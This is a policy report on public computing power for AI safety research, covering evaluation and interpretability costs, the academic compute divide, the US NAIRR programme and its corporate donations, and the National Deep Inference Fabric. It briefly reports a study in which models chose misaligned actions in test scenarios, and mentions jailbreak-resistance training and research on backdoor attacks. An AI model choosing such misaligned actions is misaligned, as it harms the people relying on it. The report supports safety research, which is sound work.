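# Public computing power for AI safety research and regulation

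## What safety research needs computing power for, and who has it

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Public compute is the part that a government pays for or directs and offers to users on public terms. Much of the largest capacity belongs to technology companies that also build or host the most capable models, so outsiders who want to examine those models often depend on the same companies.

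Researchers have been asking governments for an alternative for some years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) recommended that public funding bodies spend substantially more on compute for academics, so that academics could check the claims companies make about their systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) later included the idea in a broader account of policy. Because chips are physical objects, a government can count them and grant or refuse them to users, which is impractical with data and algorithms because they are so easily copied. Allocating compute is therefore one way for a government to get more of the work it wants, including safety research.

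AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail, deceive, escape control or help people do harm, and how to prevent these problems. Regulators who check AI systems for such risks need many of the same tools. How much public computing power helps both groups depends on how much their work requires, which differs by a factor of thousands between kinds of study.

### Units

Most AI models train and run on chips called GPUs. Shared facilities usually allocate time on them in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so 100 GPUs running continuously supply 876,000 GPU-hours a year, or about 700,000 if they are busy 80 per cent of the time.

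How much work a GPU-hour represents depends on the chip. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured how long various models take to train on hardware that universities own. Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), took 18 days on four of Nvidia's A100 chips and 8 days on four of the later H100s. For that job, an H100 did more than twice as much work per hour as an A100.

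Governments tend to give the peak speed of their machines in AI exaFLOPS. One AI exaFLOPS is a billion billion low-precision calculations per second. An A100 chip is rated at about 310 trillion such calculations per second at 16-bit precision, so one AI exaFLOPS corresponds to roughly 3,200 A100s. The same chip may have a higher rating at a lower precision, so two machines' figures are comparable only when both use the same precision. Machines also run well below their peak speed in actual work. When Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times for the Pythia models from rated speeds, ordinary, unoptimised training took about six times as long as the estimates.

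### What each kind of safety work consumes

The studies that need the least computing power put questions to a company's model and score the answers. The researcher sends text to the model through the company's API, a programming interface, and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. This takes money and the company's permission, but the researcher doesn't need any GPUs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running one model through HELM, a set of 42 test scenarios that Stanford released in 2022, at $85 to $10,926, depending on the model. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) reports about $300 in API charges for having Anthropic's Claude Sonnet write some 840,000 short topic descriptions. Researchers have also cut HELM's compute by a factor of 100 to 200 while leaving the ranking of models nearly unchanged.

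The cost of agent evaluations is much harder to reduce. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an agent evaluation, the model works through a task over many steps, reading files, running programs and revising its approach. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of a single pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and that of a pass over a more demanding set at more than $2,200 for the costliest of three frontier models (models among the most capable of their time). *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per agent. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and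 running everything eight times to measure this would cost about $320,000. The best-supported method of reducing the cost of agent benchmarks cuts it by a factor of two to three and a half. Token prices have fallen, but according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified has stayed roughly constant, and for some models it has risen into the thousands of dollars.

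A tight budget also distorts test results. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models and funds safety research, varied the number of tokens an agent could use before the test stopped. About 8 per cent of the problems in its cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models complete four times out of five from roughly 2 hours of a skilled person's time to 14. AISI estimates that week-long tasks would need billions of tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Where extra tokens do help, an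 evaluator who runs out of money will report a model as less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is, which is a worse error for a regulator than overstating the danger.

Some agent tests need GPUs as well as tokens, because the agent's task is to train models. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR built to measure skill at AI research, takes 56 to 336 H100-hours for one pass.

Research on a model's internals studies how the model arrives at its outputs. Researchers need the model's learned parameters, which in practice usually means using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, run and alter. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal signals into parts a person may be able to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports about 12 H100-hours to train one of the larger autoencoders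 in its comparison, and 500 to 650 to evaluate 16 of them at successive points in their training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), on a related method, reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s, a newer chip. The studies in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* used 180 to 220 A100-hours altogether, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. The totals from at least the first two papers leave out exploratory runs, so the true budgets were larger. These are still modest amounts of computing. Large models are harder to study because they must be held in the memory of several GPUs at once, even for an experiment that lasts a minute. One solution is the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets many researchers share a single loaded copy of a model.

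Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a limited set of examples, has similar computing needs. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) describes training open-weight models to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The final recipe cost about $3 in GPU time for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and about $20 for models of 70 billion. Finding the recipe took much more computing, with more than 1,000 hours spent on safety evaluations alone, and the large models had to be spread over 64 GPUs to fit in memory. The work ran on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), Kumar, Smith and Yadav used a single workstation GPU. They showed safety examples to models in order of difficulty, which cut harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompt by 13.6 percentage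 points compared with standard training. Their models had 8 or 9 billion parameters, and they left larger ones to future work because they lacked the computing power.

A few questions can be settled only by training a model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stories about AI in a model's training text affect its behaviour. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the material about AI. Given a choice between two actions in an invented scenario, the ordinary model took the misaligned one 45 per cent of the time. Adding about 1 per cent of text describing AIs that behave well lowered the rate to 9 per cent, while adding text describing AIs that behave badly raised it to 51 per cent.

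Each of these runs took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $50,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. The team had access to Isambard, the supercomputer in Bristol, and credits this and other support with making the research possible. Even so, limited compute kept the researchers from repeating runs from different random starting points, and led them to choose several small models over fewer large ones that might have shown more sophisticated misbehaviour. Follow-up work should be cheaper, because adding the new text only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Others can therefore start from a saved model and pay for a fraction of a run.

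### The compute divide

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing power available to them. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with more access had four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, the rental of a company's machines, and 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster at three out of five or lower. Resources ranged from four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer at a liberal arts college to 10,000 data-centre GPUs in a Swiss programme for the country's universities.

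The study's sample is small, and participants volunteered through social media and word of mouth, which may have favoured people with a grievance. The study remains a standard reference, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relies on it.

Four GPUs running for a week provide 672 GPU-hours. That is enough for the autoencoder evaluations described above if the GPUs are H100s, but only a tenth of respondents could use H100s. It is a little over half of the GPU time used in the *Transcoders* study. One of the runs by Tice and colleagues would occupy four H100s for about seven months. The typical academic can therefore fine-tune and inspect small models, though slowly, but cannot train a model of useful size or load a very large one.

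Companies spend on a much larger scale. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 in 2024, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*). These totals also cover buildings, power equipment and capacity for paying customers, so they overstate what company researchers have to experiment with, though no plausible correction would close the gap.

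In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how the gap in computing power affects research. They studied 650 notable machine-learning models and classed a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its period. Academic laboratories produced about 65 per cent of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams drawn only from industry produced around 81 per cent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, 16 came from industry alone and one from academia alone. By the count Allen and Taufer cite, industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 and academia produced none.

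Academics moved to topics that need less compute and to models that companies had released. After Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers studying it or its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Despite the falling share, it is unclear whether this harms safety, because most safety research studies models that somebody else trained and benefits when good ones are free. Besiroglu and colleagues worry about companies that keep their best models to themselves, since outsiders cannot scrutinize those models and the companies have little incentive to publish their faults. They therefore recommend public compute for work that industry is likely to neglect, with the interpretability, safety and security of large models high on the list. They also recommend arrangements for outsiders to access models that companies do not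 release.

By contrast, a survey of AI researchers suggests that their projects depend more on talent than on compute. Micah Musser and colleagues ran it in mid-2022 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the results in 2023. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account. The survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90 per cent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to its success, and 52 per cent said this of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and a fifth would buy compute first. Some 43 per cent had not rejected any project in two years for lack of compute. Academics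 reported using about as many GPU-hours as researchers in industry and were not significantly more worried about the future.

The two findings cover different groups of researchers. Besiroglu and colleagues counted who builds the largest models, which few researchers of any kind do. The CSET survey covered the whole field, including robotics and computer vision, where much good work runs on small machines. In that survey, the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, and academics among them were the most worried of all. The survey also misses some of the shortage, because researchers who give up on an experiment before planning it will not report having rejected it. One respondent wrote of deliberately picking projects that compute would not block. Even so, 76 per cent of respondents had revised a project at least sometimes because compute was short,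 which is hard to reconcile with the view that compute hardly matters.

The survey has weaknesses. Fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 31,000 people on its contact list responded. The GPU-hours it compared may have been on quite different chips, as Gelles and colleagues acknowledge.

The larger problem is that the survey dates from mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and before long agent evaluations, now among the most expensive items in safety work, were routine. Allen and Taufer cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months, so a university machine bought in 2022 has fallen far behind the models its owner might want to study. Compute has probably also become a bigger constraint relative to talent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used an AI assistant to write and review code, and as such tools speed up programming, researchers will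 spend a larger share of their waiting time on GPUs. This is an inference, since neither survey has data later than April 2024. The finding about talent still matters because large clusters need engineers to run them and users who know how to use them. A government that buys chips without paying for either will get less research than the purchase price implies.

### Forms of provision

A government can supply computing power by buying a machine, renting one, handing out credits or arranging for companies to donate capacity. The choice affects the price and which of the studies above the recipient can carry out.

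Owning a server is cheapest when it stays busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s at under $200,000, and the price of reserving the same server from Amazon's cloud for five years at about $650,000. At those prices, buying pays for itself in roughly a year and a half, not counting electricity and staff. The owner also sets the rules of use and can keep results and sensitive material in-house. But the owner bears the risk that the hardware will become outdated. By 2024, two H100s at $60,000 could train Pythia-1B in about the same time as four A100s at $85,000.

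Rented cloud capacity avoids that risk and can be expanded for a month and then reduced, so it suits an urgent test better than a university cluster with a three-day queue. Credits are prepaid use of a company's services. Cloud credits buy time on rented machines, where the researcher can run any open-weight model. API credits buy queries to models that the company hosts, and for many outsiders they are the only way to study a closed frontier model. A public supercomputer, however large, can run agents' tools and score their answers, but the closed model stays on the developer's machines. Querying or inspecting it requires model access, which is the developer's permission and the technical means to do so.

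Donated computing power costs the public little, but it comes from companies with an interest in what researchers find, and they can withdraw it or attach conditions. Credits raise the same problem to a lesser degree, even when the government pays for them, because the company whose model is being studied still decides who may use it and on what terms.

To judge whether any public scheme has enough capacity for safety work, we need to know how many GPU-hours, credits or machines it supplies, how much of that goes to safety work, and how much such work uses. An exaFLOPS figure alone is not enough, because a machine that also serves climate science and drug discovery may have very little capacity left for safety.

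Governance concerns who decides how much computing power each user gets. The allocation process may favour scientific merit, commercial promise, regional balance or safety, and even a rule that looks neutral can favour some applicants over others. Gelles and colleagues warned that heavy users are likely to be the keenest applicants for new public compute, so opening it to everyone could widen the gaps it was meant to reduce.

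A public computer is usually reserved for researchers in the jurisdiction that paid for it, whether that is a US state, a nation or a group of nations. The models they study may come from another country, and a dangerous model can do harm in places that paid for none of the testing.

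## The US National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US federal programme that gives researchers and teachers free use of computing power, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), an agency that funds university research, leads it. In 2023 a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on NAIRR over six years. NSF has instead run a pilot using existing public supercomputers and donations from companies, and in September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to coordinate the permanent programme.

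### The 2023 plan

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to form the NAIRR Task Force. According to NSF, its twelve expert members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations, and started work in June 2021. The task force published its plan as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). It was mainly concerned with the compute divide, and it named AI safety, auditing and testing among the fields that would gain from wider access.

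Of the $2.6 billion, $2.25 billion was for "resource providers", the universities, national laboratories and companies that would supply machines, data and software. Federal agencies would make $750 million of new awards every two years, each lasting six years, so that a third of the equipment was always fairly new. About $60 million a year would pay for a central organisation to run the service, and another $5 million a year for an outside evaluator.

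For this money, the task force expected 48 to 60 million hours a year on four-GPU machines at launch, or roughly 190 to 240 million GPU-hours, and three times as much after about two years. That would give 50,000 users, and later 150,000, about 4,000 GPU-hours each per year, equivalent to using a four-GPU machine for six weeks. This is ample for most research on open-weight models and more than three times what *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used. Alternatively, the launch capacity could support 25,000 users and up to 40 teams a year working at the scale of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

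The budget looks small for these targets. The task force took one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, adjusted it for unmet demand, and estimated a cost of about $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, 150,000 users would cost about $8 billion. Cheaper hardware and light use by students would narrow the gap, but the plan would have left little margin even if Congress had fully funded it.

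The task force wanted to avoid a programme that served only one agency's mission. A majority recommended that NSF administer the resource, with a steering committee of senior officials from many agencies setting the strategy and choosing the providers. A body outside government would run daily operations, advised by four boards on science, technology, ethics and users' needs.

Agencies would receive part of the computing time to hand out alongside their research grants, and the central organisation would distribute the rest by peer review. Its staff would decide small requests (about $1,000 of computing) within two weeks, and panels would meet every quarter to judge larger ones. The organisation's leaders could also give out 5 to 10 per cent of the total at their discretion in emergencies, as other public computing centres had done for COVID-19 research. This reserve is the part of the design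 best suited to urgent safety questions, such as whether a newly released model has a dangerous ability, because a quarterly panel would be too slow.

The security design had two zones. NAIRR-Open would work like an ordinary academic computing service, with a single login. NAIRR-Secure would consist of closed environments for legally protected data such as medical records. Both would follow the Five Safes, a set of rules under which staff vet the project and the people, control the setting and the data, and check what leaves the system. The planners mostly had privacy in mind, and the plan's examples of secure work involve confidential records. When a team tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the sensitive material is instead what the model produces. The check on outgoing results would help with that.

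### From pilot to operations centre

The pilot opened in January 2024. NSF assembled it from resources contributed by other agencies and companies, and eventually had 13 federal and 28 outside partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer. The department's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* also lists university systems in California, Texas and Indiana, and refers researchers who need the department's largest machines to a separate competition.

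The pilot was due to end in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026). In autumn 2025, NSF invited bids for a permanent operations centre in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), with proposals due in February 2026. The San Diego Supercomputer Center won, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The operations centre's tasks include running a national portal for applicants, coordinating the providers, training users and collecting their views through a forum (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

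The award of $35 million over five years comes to $7 million a year, about a ninth of what the task force wanted for central operations and not much more than it wanted for evaluation alone. The money also has a narrower purpose than the $2.6 billion. GrantExec's listing of the terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, states that the grant covers operations and coordination but not research or buying infrastructure. The centre therefore has no equivalent of the $375 million a year that the task force planned for machines, data and software.

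NSF pays for large university computers through other programmes, and the Texas centre leads one of the biggest, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Its director, Dan Stanzione, who sat on the task force, expects that facility to supply capacity NAIRR users will need. But scientists in other fields also use such machines, and the operations centre cannot buy more when demand grows. Oversight is also weaker than proposed. Neither Bruch nor NSF, in its announcement of the award, mentions an ethics board or an outside evaluator.

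NAIRR still has no basis in statute. The CREATE AI Act would provide one, and it has sponsors from both parties, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, cites the task force's report in its findings. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. In early September, LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no action after that vote, so the full House had yet to vote on the bill. Passing it would make NAIRR harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate money for machines.

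Congress could also put NAIRR into law through a broader AI framework instead of this bill. Roll Call (2026) reported that Obernolte was working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a draft that would write both NAIRR and the federal body that tests AI models into law. The draft would also override many state AI laws. If it became the main route, the future of public research computing could depend on a largely unrelated dispute about state regulation.

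### How a project gets computing time

Applicants must be based in the United States, at a university, non-profit organisation or government body, or at a small company with a federal grant. They write up to three pages on what they want to find out, how many hours of computing time they need, which machine would suit them and what experience they have. NAIRR has separate tracks for start-up projects, full research projects, teaching and "deep partnerships" with particular companies. A March 2026 copy of the programme's home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, shows that the programme relied on volunteers to review proposals.

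The NAIRR Pilot reviews requests monthly. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* said that requests received by the 15th would get a decision by the end of that month, while the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the end of the following month as typical. Both are much faster than the quarterly panels the task force had in mind. Approved projects run for a year. Requests have no formal size limit, and if the preferred machine is full, staff move the project to another if space allows.

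NAIRR provides no money for salaries or other costs, so applicants are expected to have funding for the research already. This restricts safety research, some of which takes place in small organisations without large grants. NAIRR also does not address the shortage of people that the CSET survey indicated.

According to Bruch, the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. NSF gives a figure of more than 800 research projects, and classroom awards probably explain most of the difference. The pilot has projects in all 50 states, but it is far from the task force's figure of 50,000 users at launch. It was also short of capacity from the start. When NSF announced the first 35 projects in May 2024, its director said that 50 had received positive reviews but that there were not yet resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's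 *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

### Company donations and their terms

The task force wanted federal money to sustain NAIRR and companies to serve mainly as paid suppliers. During the pilot, companies instead contributed much of the capacity themselves. These are the main offers on NSF's list of partners, with their conditions.

| Donor | Offer | Terms |
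|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing | Computing is on NVIDIA's own cloud platform |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits | For use on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with access to OpenAI models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and teaching at historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
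| Anthropic | API access to its Claude model | Ten researchers working on climate change |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits | At least 20 research projects |
| Cerebras | Up to four exaFLOPS of AI computing | On Cerebras machines, with company staff helping to select and define projects |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours | Training a foundation model for scientific research |
| Meta | Collaboration on research with its Llama models | Within the models' licences |

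The donations with a stated dollar value add up to about $57 million, of which NVIDIA and Microsoft account for $50 million. The $44 million in computing from those two companies would buy 17.6 million GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour. Another partner's pledge of a million GPU-hours and EleutherAI's contribution bring the total to about 19 million for the whole pilot. The task force had wanted at least ten times that in the first year alone. The estimate leaves out the federal machines and the donors that gave no figures. It may also be too high, because companies presumably value their donations at their own prices, which can be well above $2.50 an hour.

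The conditions on a donation can exclude safety research. Anthropic's offer, for example, supports climate researchers who use Claude but not researchers who want to find out whether Claude deceives its users. OpenAI's $1 million is the only large donation reserved for safety and related questions, but, as is usual with credits, the company being studied sets the terms.

The sum is also small compared with the cost of agent evaluations. It would pay for about 25 exercises on the scale of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or three if each included the repeated runs needed to measure reliability. The credits buy queries only to OpenAI's models, so they cannot pay for testing a competitor's models for comparison.

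Donors can also influence which research is chosen. Cerebras offered its scientists' time to help select projects. In 2025 Microsoft set the subjects for its deep partnerships, which AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* lists as drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits for these, more than three times what OpenAI offered for safety. Even a donation without conditions brings a company some return, since students who learn on its products may become customers or employees. The task force mentioned recruitment as a benefit that might attract partners.

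In its first call for projects, the NAIRR Pilot required teams to have results that were "open and publishable" and said it would post each project's title, abstract and lead researcher. These rules would make it hard for a donor to suppress an unwelcome finding. They are not evidence that any company has blocked or steered a study. The more likely problem is that critical studies never start because nobody has donated the access they need. Donations also run out, and the Argonne facility warned applicants that resources would leave the pilot once other projects had claimed them. A research group that plans to test successive models over several years can't rely on donated resources.

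### How much reaches safety work

The pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed five example aims: testing and validating AI systems, improving accuracy while controlling bias, making models more interpretable and private, protecting them from adversarial attacks, and assuring that they follow societal values and safety guarantees. The list covers most of the technical safety research described in the previous section, but also a good deal of ordinary engineering, such as making models more accurate.

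The awards reflected this breadth. The University of Utah reported that the first 35 projects included studies of language-model safety and security, privacy, and synthetic data. Vivek Srikumar's team at Utah received 20,000 hours on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois, for its project on compressing language models. Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Projects Greenlighted in National AI Research Resource Pilot* (2024) describes awards to Stanford for robotics and for computer vision in hospitals, in a round that also included agriculture and biochemistry. These may well be good projects, but a substantial part of the computing capacity went to other subjects even though the call's stated theme was safety.

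From May 2024, research on AI "safety, reliability, security, and privacy" became only one of 13 focus areas in the new call. Others included AI for scientific discovery, cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing.

As a rough estimate, safety's share of the resource is plausibly between 2 and 8 per cent. The upper figure assumes that projects are spread evenly over the 13 listed areas, which would put 60 to 70 of the 800 to 900 awards in the safety area. The lower figure is based on OpenAI's donation of $1 million for safety and related research, which is less than 2 per cent of the donations with a stated value. Both figures are inferred from the programme's terms rather than from a count of actual projects.

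The true share could be outside this range. Projects are unlikely to be spread evenly, and much of the work in the safety area may be about privacy or reliability, but safety researchers can also use general capacity as well as capacity reserved for them. In March 2026, the home page featured a project on backdoor attacks, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model, and another on security flaws in models that write code. Classifying every award by its published title and abstract would give a firmer figure, as long as studies of deception, misuse and loss of control were counted separately from work on accuracy. This method would still give a project with 500 GPU-hours the same weight as one with 50,000.

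Even 2 per cent of the estimated 19 million donated GPU-hours is about 370,000, enough for 18 of the training runs in *Alignment Pretraining* or about 300 studies on the scale of the transcoder work. Eight per cent would be four times as much, and these figures exclude the federal machines. Researchers can also use the National Deep Inference Fabric to study model internals. The pilot has therefore been a meaningful source of computing power for safety research on open-weight models. It has helped much less with research on closed frontier models, which is limited by credits and permission.

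### Does general provision speed up AI capabilities?

If most of NAIRR's capacity goes to work other than safety research, the programme might do more to make AI powerful than to make it safe. Researchers with more computing power develop better training methods, and since they publish their results, companies can adopt them for free. They also train students whom companies then hire. Someone who believes that AI capabilities are already advancing faster than the means to control them could reasonably conclude that a general subsidy makes matters worse.

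NAIRR is too small to have this effect through computing power alone. The donations to the pilot that have a stated dollar value add up to less than 0.01% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026. Any acceleration would have to come through ideas and people, where small sums can matter. The Utah project is an example. Compressing language models makes them cheaper for companies to run, but it also lets an academic with four GPUs study a model that would otherwise not fit in memory.

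Far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so the same number of GPU-hours adds proportionally more to safety research than to capabilities research. A programme could therefore improve the balance between the two while giving most of its capacity to other uses. However, it would have to reach a fair number of safety researchers, and NAIRR has no mechanism to ensure that it does.

The National AI Research Resource could favour safety work that industry underprovides, as Besiroglu and colleagues recommended. A company can sell a more capable model, but it earns little from research that exposes faults in its own products or helps its competitors avoid theirs. Public money has more effect on such work than on research a company would have paid for anyway. But much of the work called safety research is commercially valuable. Companies have good reason to make models follow instructions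 and resist simple misuse, because customers want this. Reviewers would have to judge whether anyone else would do the work, rather than whether the applicant calls it safety. They would sometimes be wrong, and applicants would learn to present their projects as work nobody else would do.

The first NAIRR call had six review criteria: fit with the theme, readiness, feasibility, need for NAIRR's computing resources, the team's experience, and the estimated amount of computing and data required. None concerned whether a company would do the research anyway or whether the results might speed up progress in AI capabilities. The preference for experienced teams that can show quick progress may count against newcomers to a neglected field.

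NSF sees early, risky research as something the market neglects, and it describes NAIRR as supporting such work "long before" the results are commercially viable. That is a sound reason for public funding, but it favours work that companies will eventually profit from, which includes much capabilities research. The programme's official goals suggest a similar preference. The first is to accelerate AI and AI-powered discovery, and the last is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust".

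The new operations centre also has ties to the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, said its work was aligned with the initiative because it gives more researchers a path to computing power, data and training. Describing the centre's work on data, Bruch mentions scientific fields including biomedicine, fusion energy and materials science. A model that predicts the properties of an alloy does little to make general-purpose AI more capable, so the centre's ties to the initiative are a weaker reason to worry about accelerating AI than they may appear. Microsoft's chip-design partnership is a stronger reason, because better chips make all AI cheaper to train and run.

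Safety research is more likely to suffer from competition for the same computing hours. Interpretability research still fits one of NAIRR's official goals, but its researchers have to compete with applicants from every science, and more of them will apply as AI spreads through those fields. Setting aside a fixed share for neglected safety work would solve this without requiring reviewers to rank a study of deception against one of cancer. Britain similarly reserves access to public machines for its AI Security Institute. Congress might resist, since NAIRR probably appeals to both parties largely because it offers something to every field and every state. A reserve of 5 or 10 per cent would leave most of that appeal intact, and the task force had already proposed a discretionary share of that size for emergencies.

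### What the federal testing body has

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for the government's own tests of frontier models. There seems to be no published figure for CAISI's own computing power. NIST is listed as contributing expertise in testing and risk management to NAIRR, but no computers.

On the day it approved the CREATE AI Act, the House Science Committee also voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish CAISI in law. Members added several tasks for the centre, including research on interpretability and the assessment of AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Obernolte proposed raising the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and letting it hire enough technical experts, but withdrew both amendments. CAISI could therefore be given more duties without any assurance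 of the money and staff to carry them out.

Federal agencies may apply to NAIRR, so CAISI could in principle use it to test open-weight models. But the first call's terms would suit CAISI badly, because staff from several sites read each request and teams must publish their findings. A government tester may need to keep secret that a model gives useful help with a weapon. To test a closed model, CAISI would need the developer's cooperation however many GPUs it had.

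## The National Deep Inference Fabric: one shared service for studying model internals

Projects in the NAIRR pilot receive hours on a machine and have to set up their own models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which NSF also funds, keeps large open-weight models running and lets many researchers experiment on the same copy over the internet. Unlike commercial APIs, NDIF lets them read and change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between prompt and answer.

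NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston to build the service. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists a term of May 2024 to April 2028 and shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. NSF expected the service to help many fields, including medicine and the humanities. NSF's programme director for NDIF also mentioned research into what makes language models safe and secure.

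### Why large models get less study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 papers on model internals. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that score below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 per cent. Much more capable open-weight models were available by then. Some researchers prefer small models because they are easier to understand, so the survey doesn't show how much of the gap between the models studied and the models available is due to a lack of hardware.

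Memory is a clear obstacle, though. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, each taking two bytes at 16-bit precision, so the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes. The A100 and H100 GPUs in research clusters often have 80 gigabytes each, so the model needs at least eleven of them. A team would probably use 16, because servers usually hold eight GPUs and the experiment itself needs memory too. The typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues had four GPUs.

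A hundred teams would need at least 1,100 GPUs to load a copy of the model each, but only eleven to share one copy. Over a year, the separate copies would use 9.6 million GPU-hours, which cost about $24 million at $2.50 an hour, while the shared copy would use 96,000, which cost about $240,000. The real saving is smaller because a team with its own copy could give up its GPUs between experiments, although it would then have to load the 810 gigabytes again each time.

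Sharing works because many experiments on model internals are short. If a hundred teams took turns on one copy of a model, each would get about 14 minutes per day, and according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, a task may take only a fraction of a second. But 14 minutes is of little use for a long agent evaluation, or for training a large sparse autoencoder, which needs activations from a great deal of text. These jobs use the chips continuously, so a hundred teams running them would need many copies of the model whether or not they shared a service.

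### How an experiment runs

Researchers write their experiments in Python with NNsight, a free software library from the same team. In one of the paper's examples, the user gives a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the", sets three neurons (individual internal signals) in one of its middle layers to 10, and asks for the next word. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

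The user's computer holds only an outline of the model, without the parameters. NNsight uses the outline to record the experiment as a graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model's calculation. Nothing runs until the graph is complete. NNsight then sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that already hold the model. A very large model occupies several GPUs, so each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the parameters. The server runs the prompt through the model, carries out the user's operations at the chosen points and returns only the values the user asked to save.

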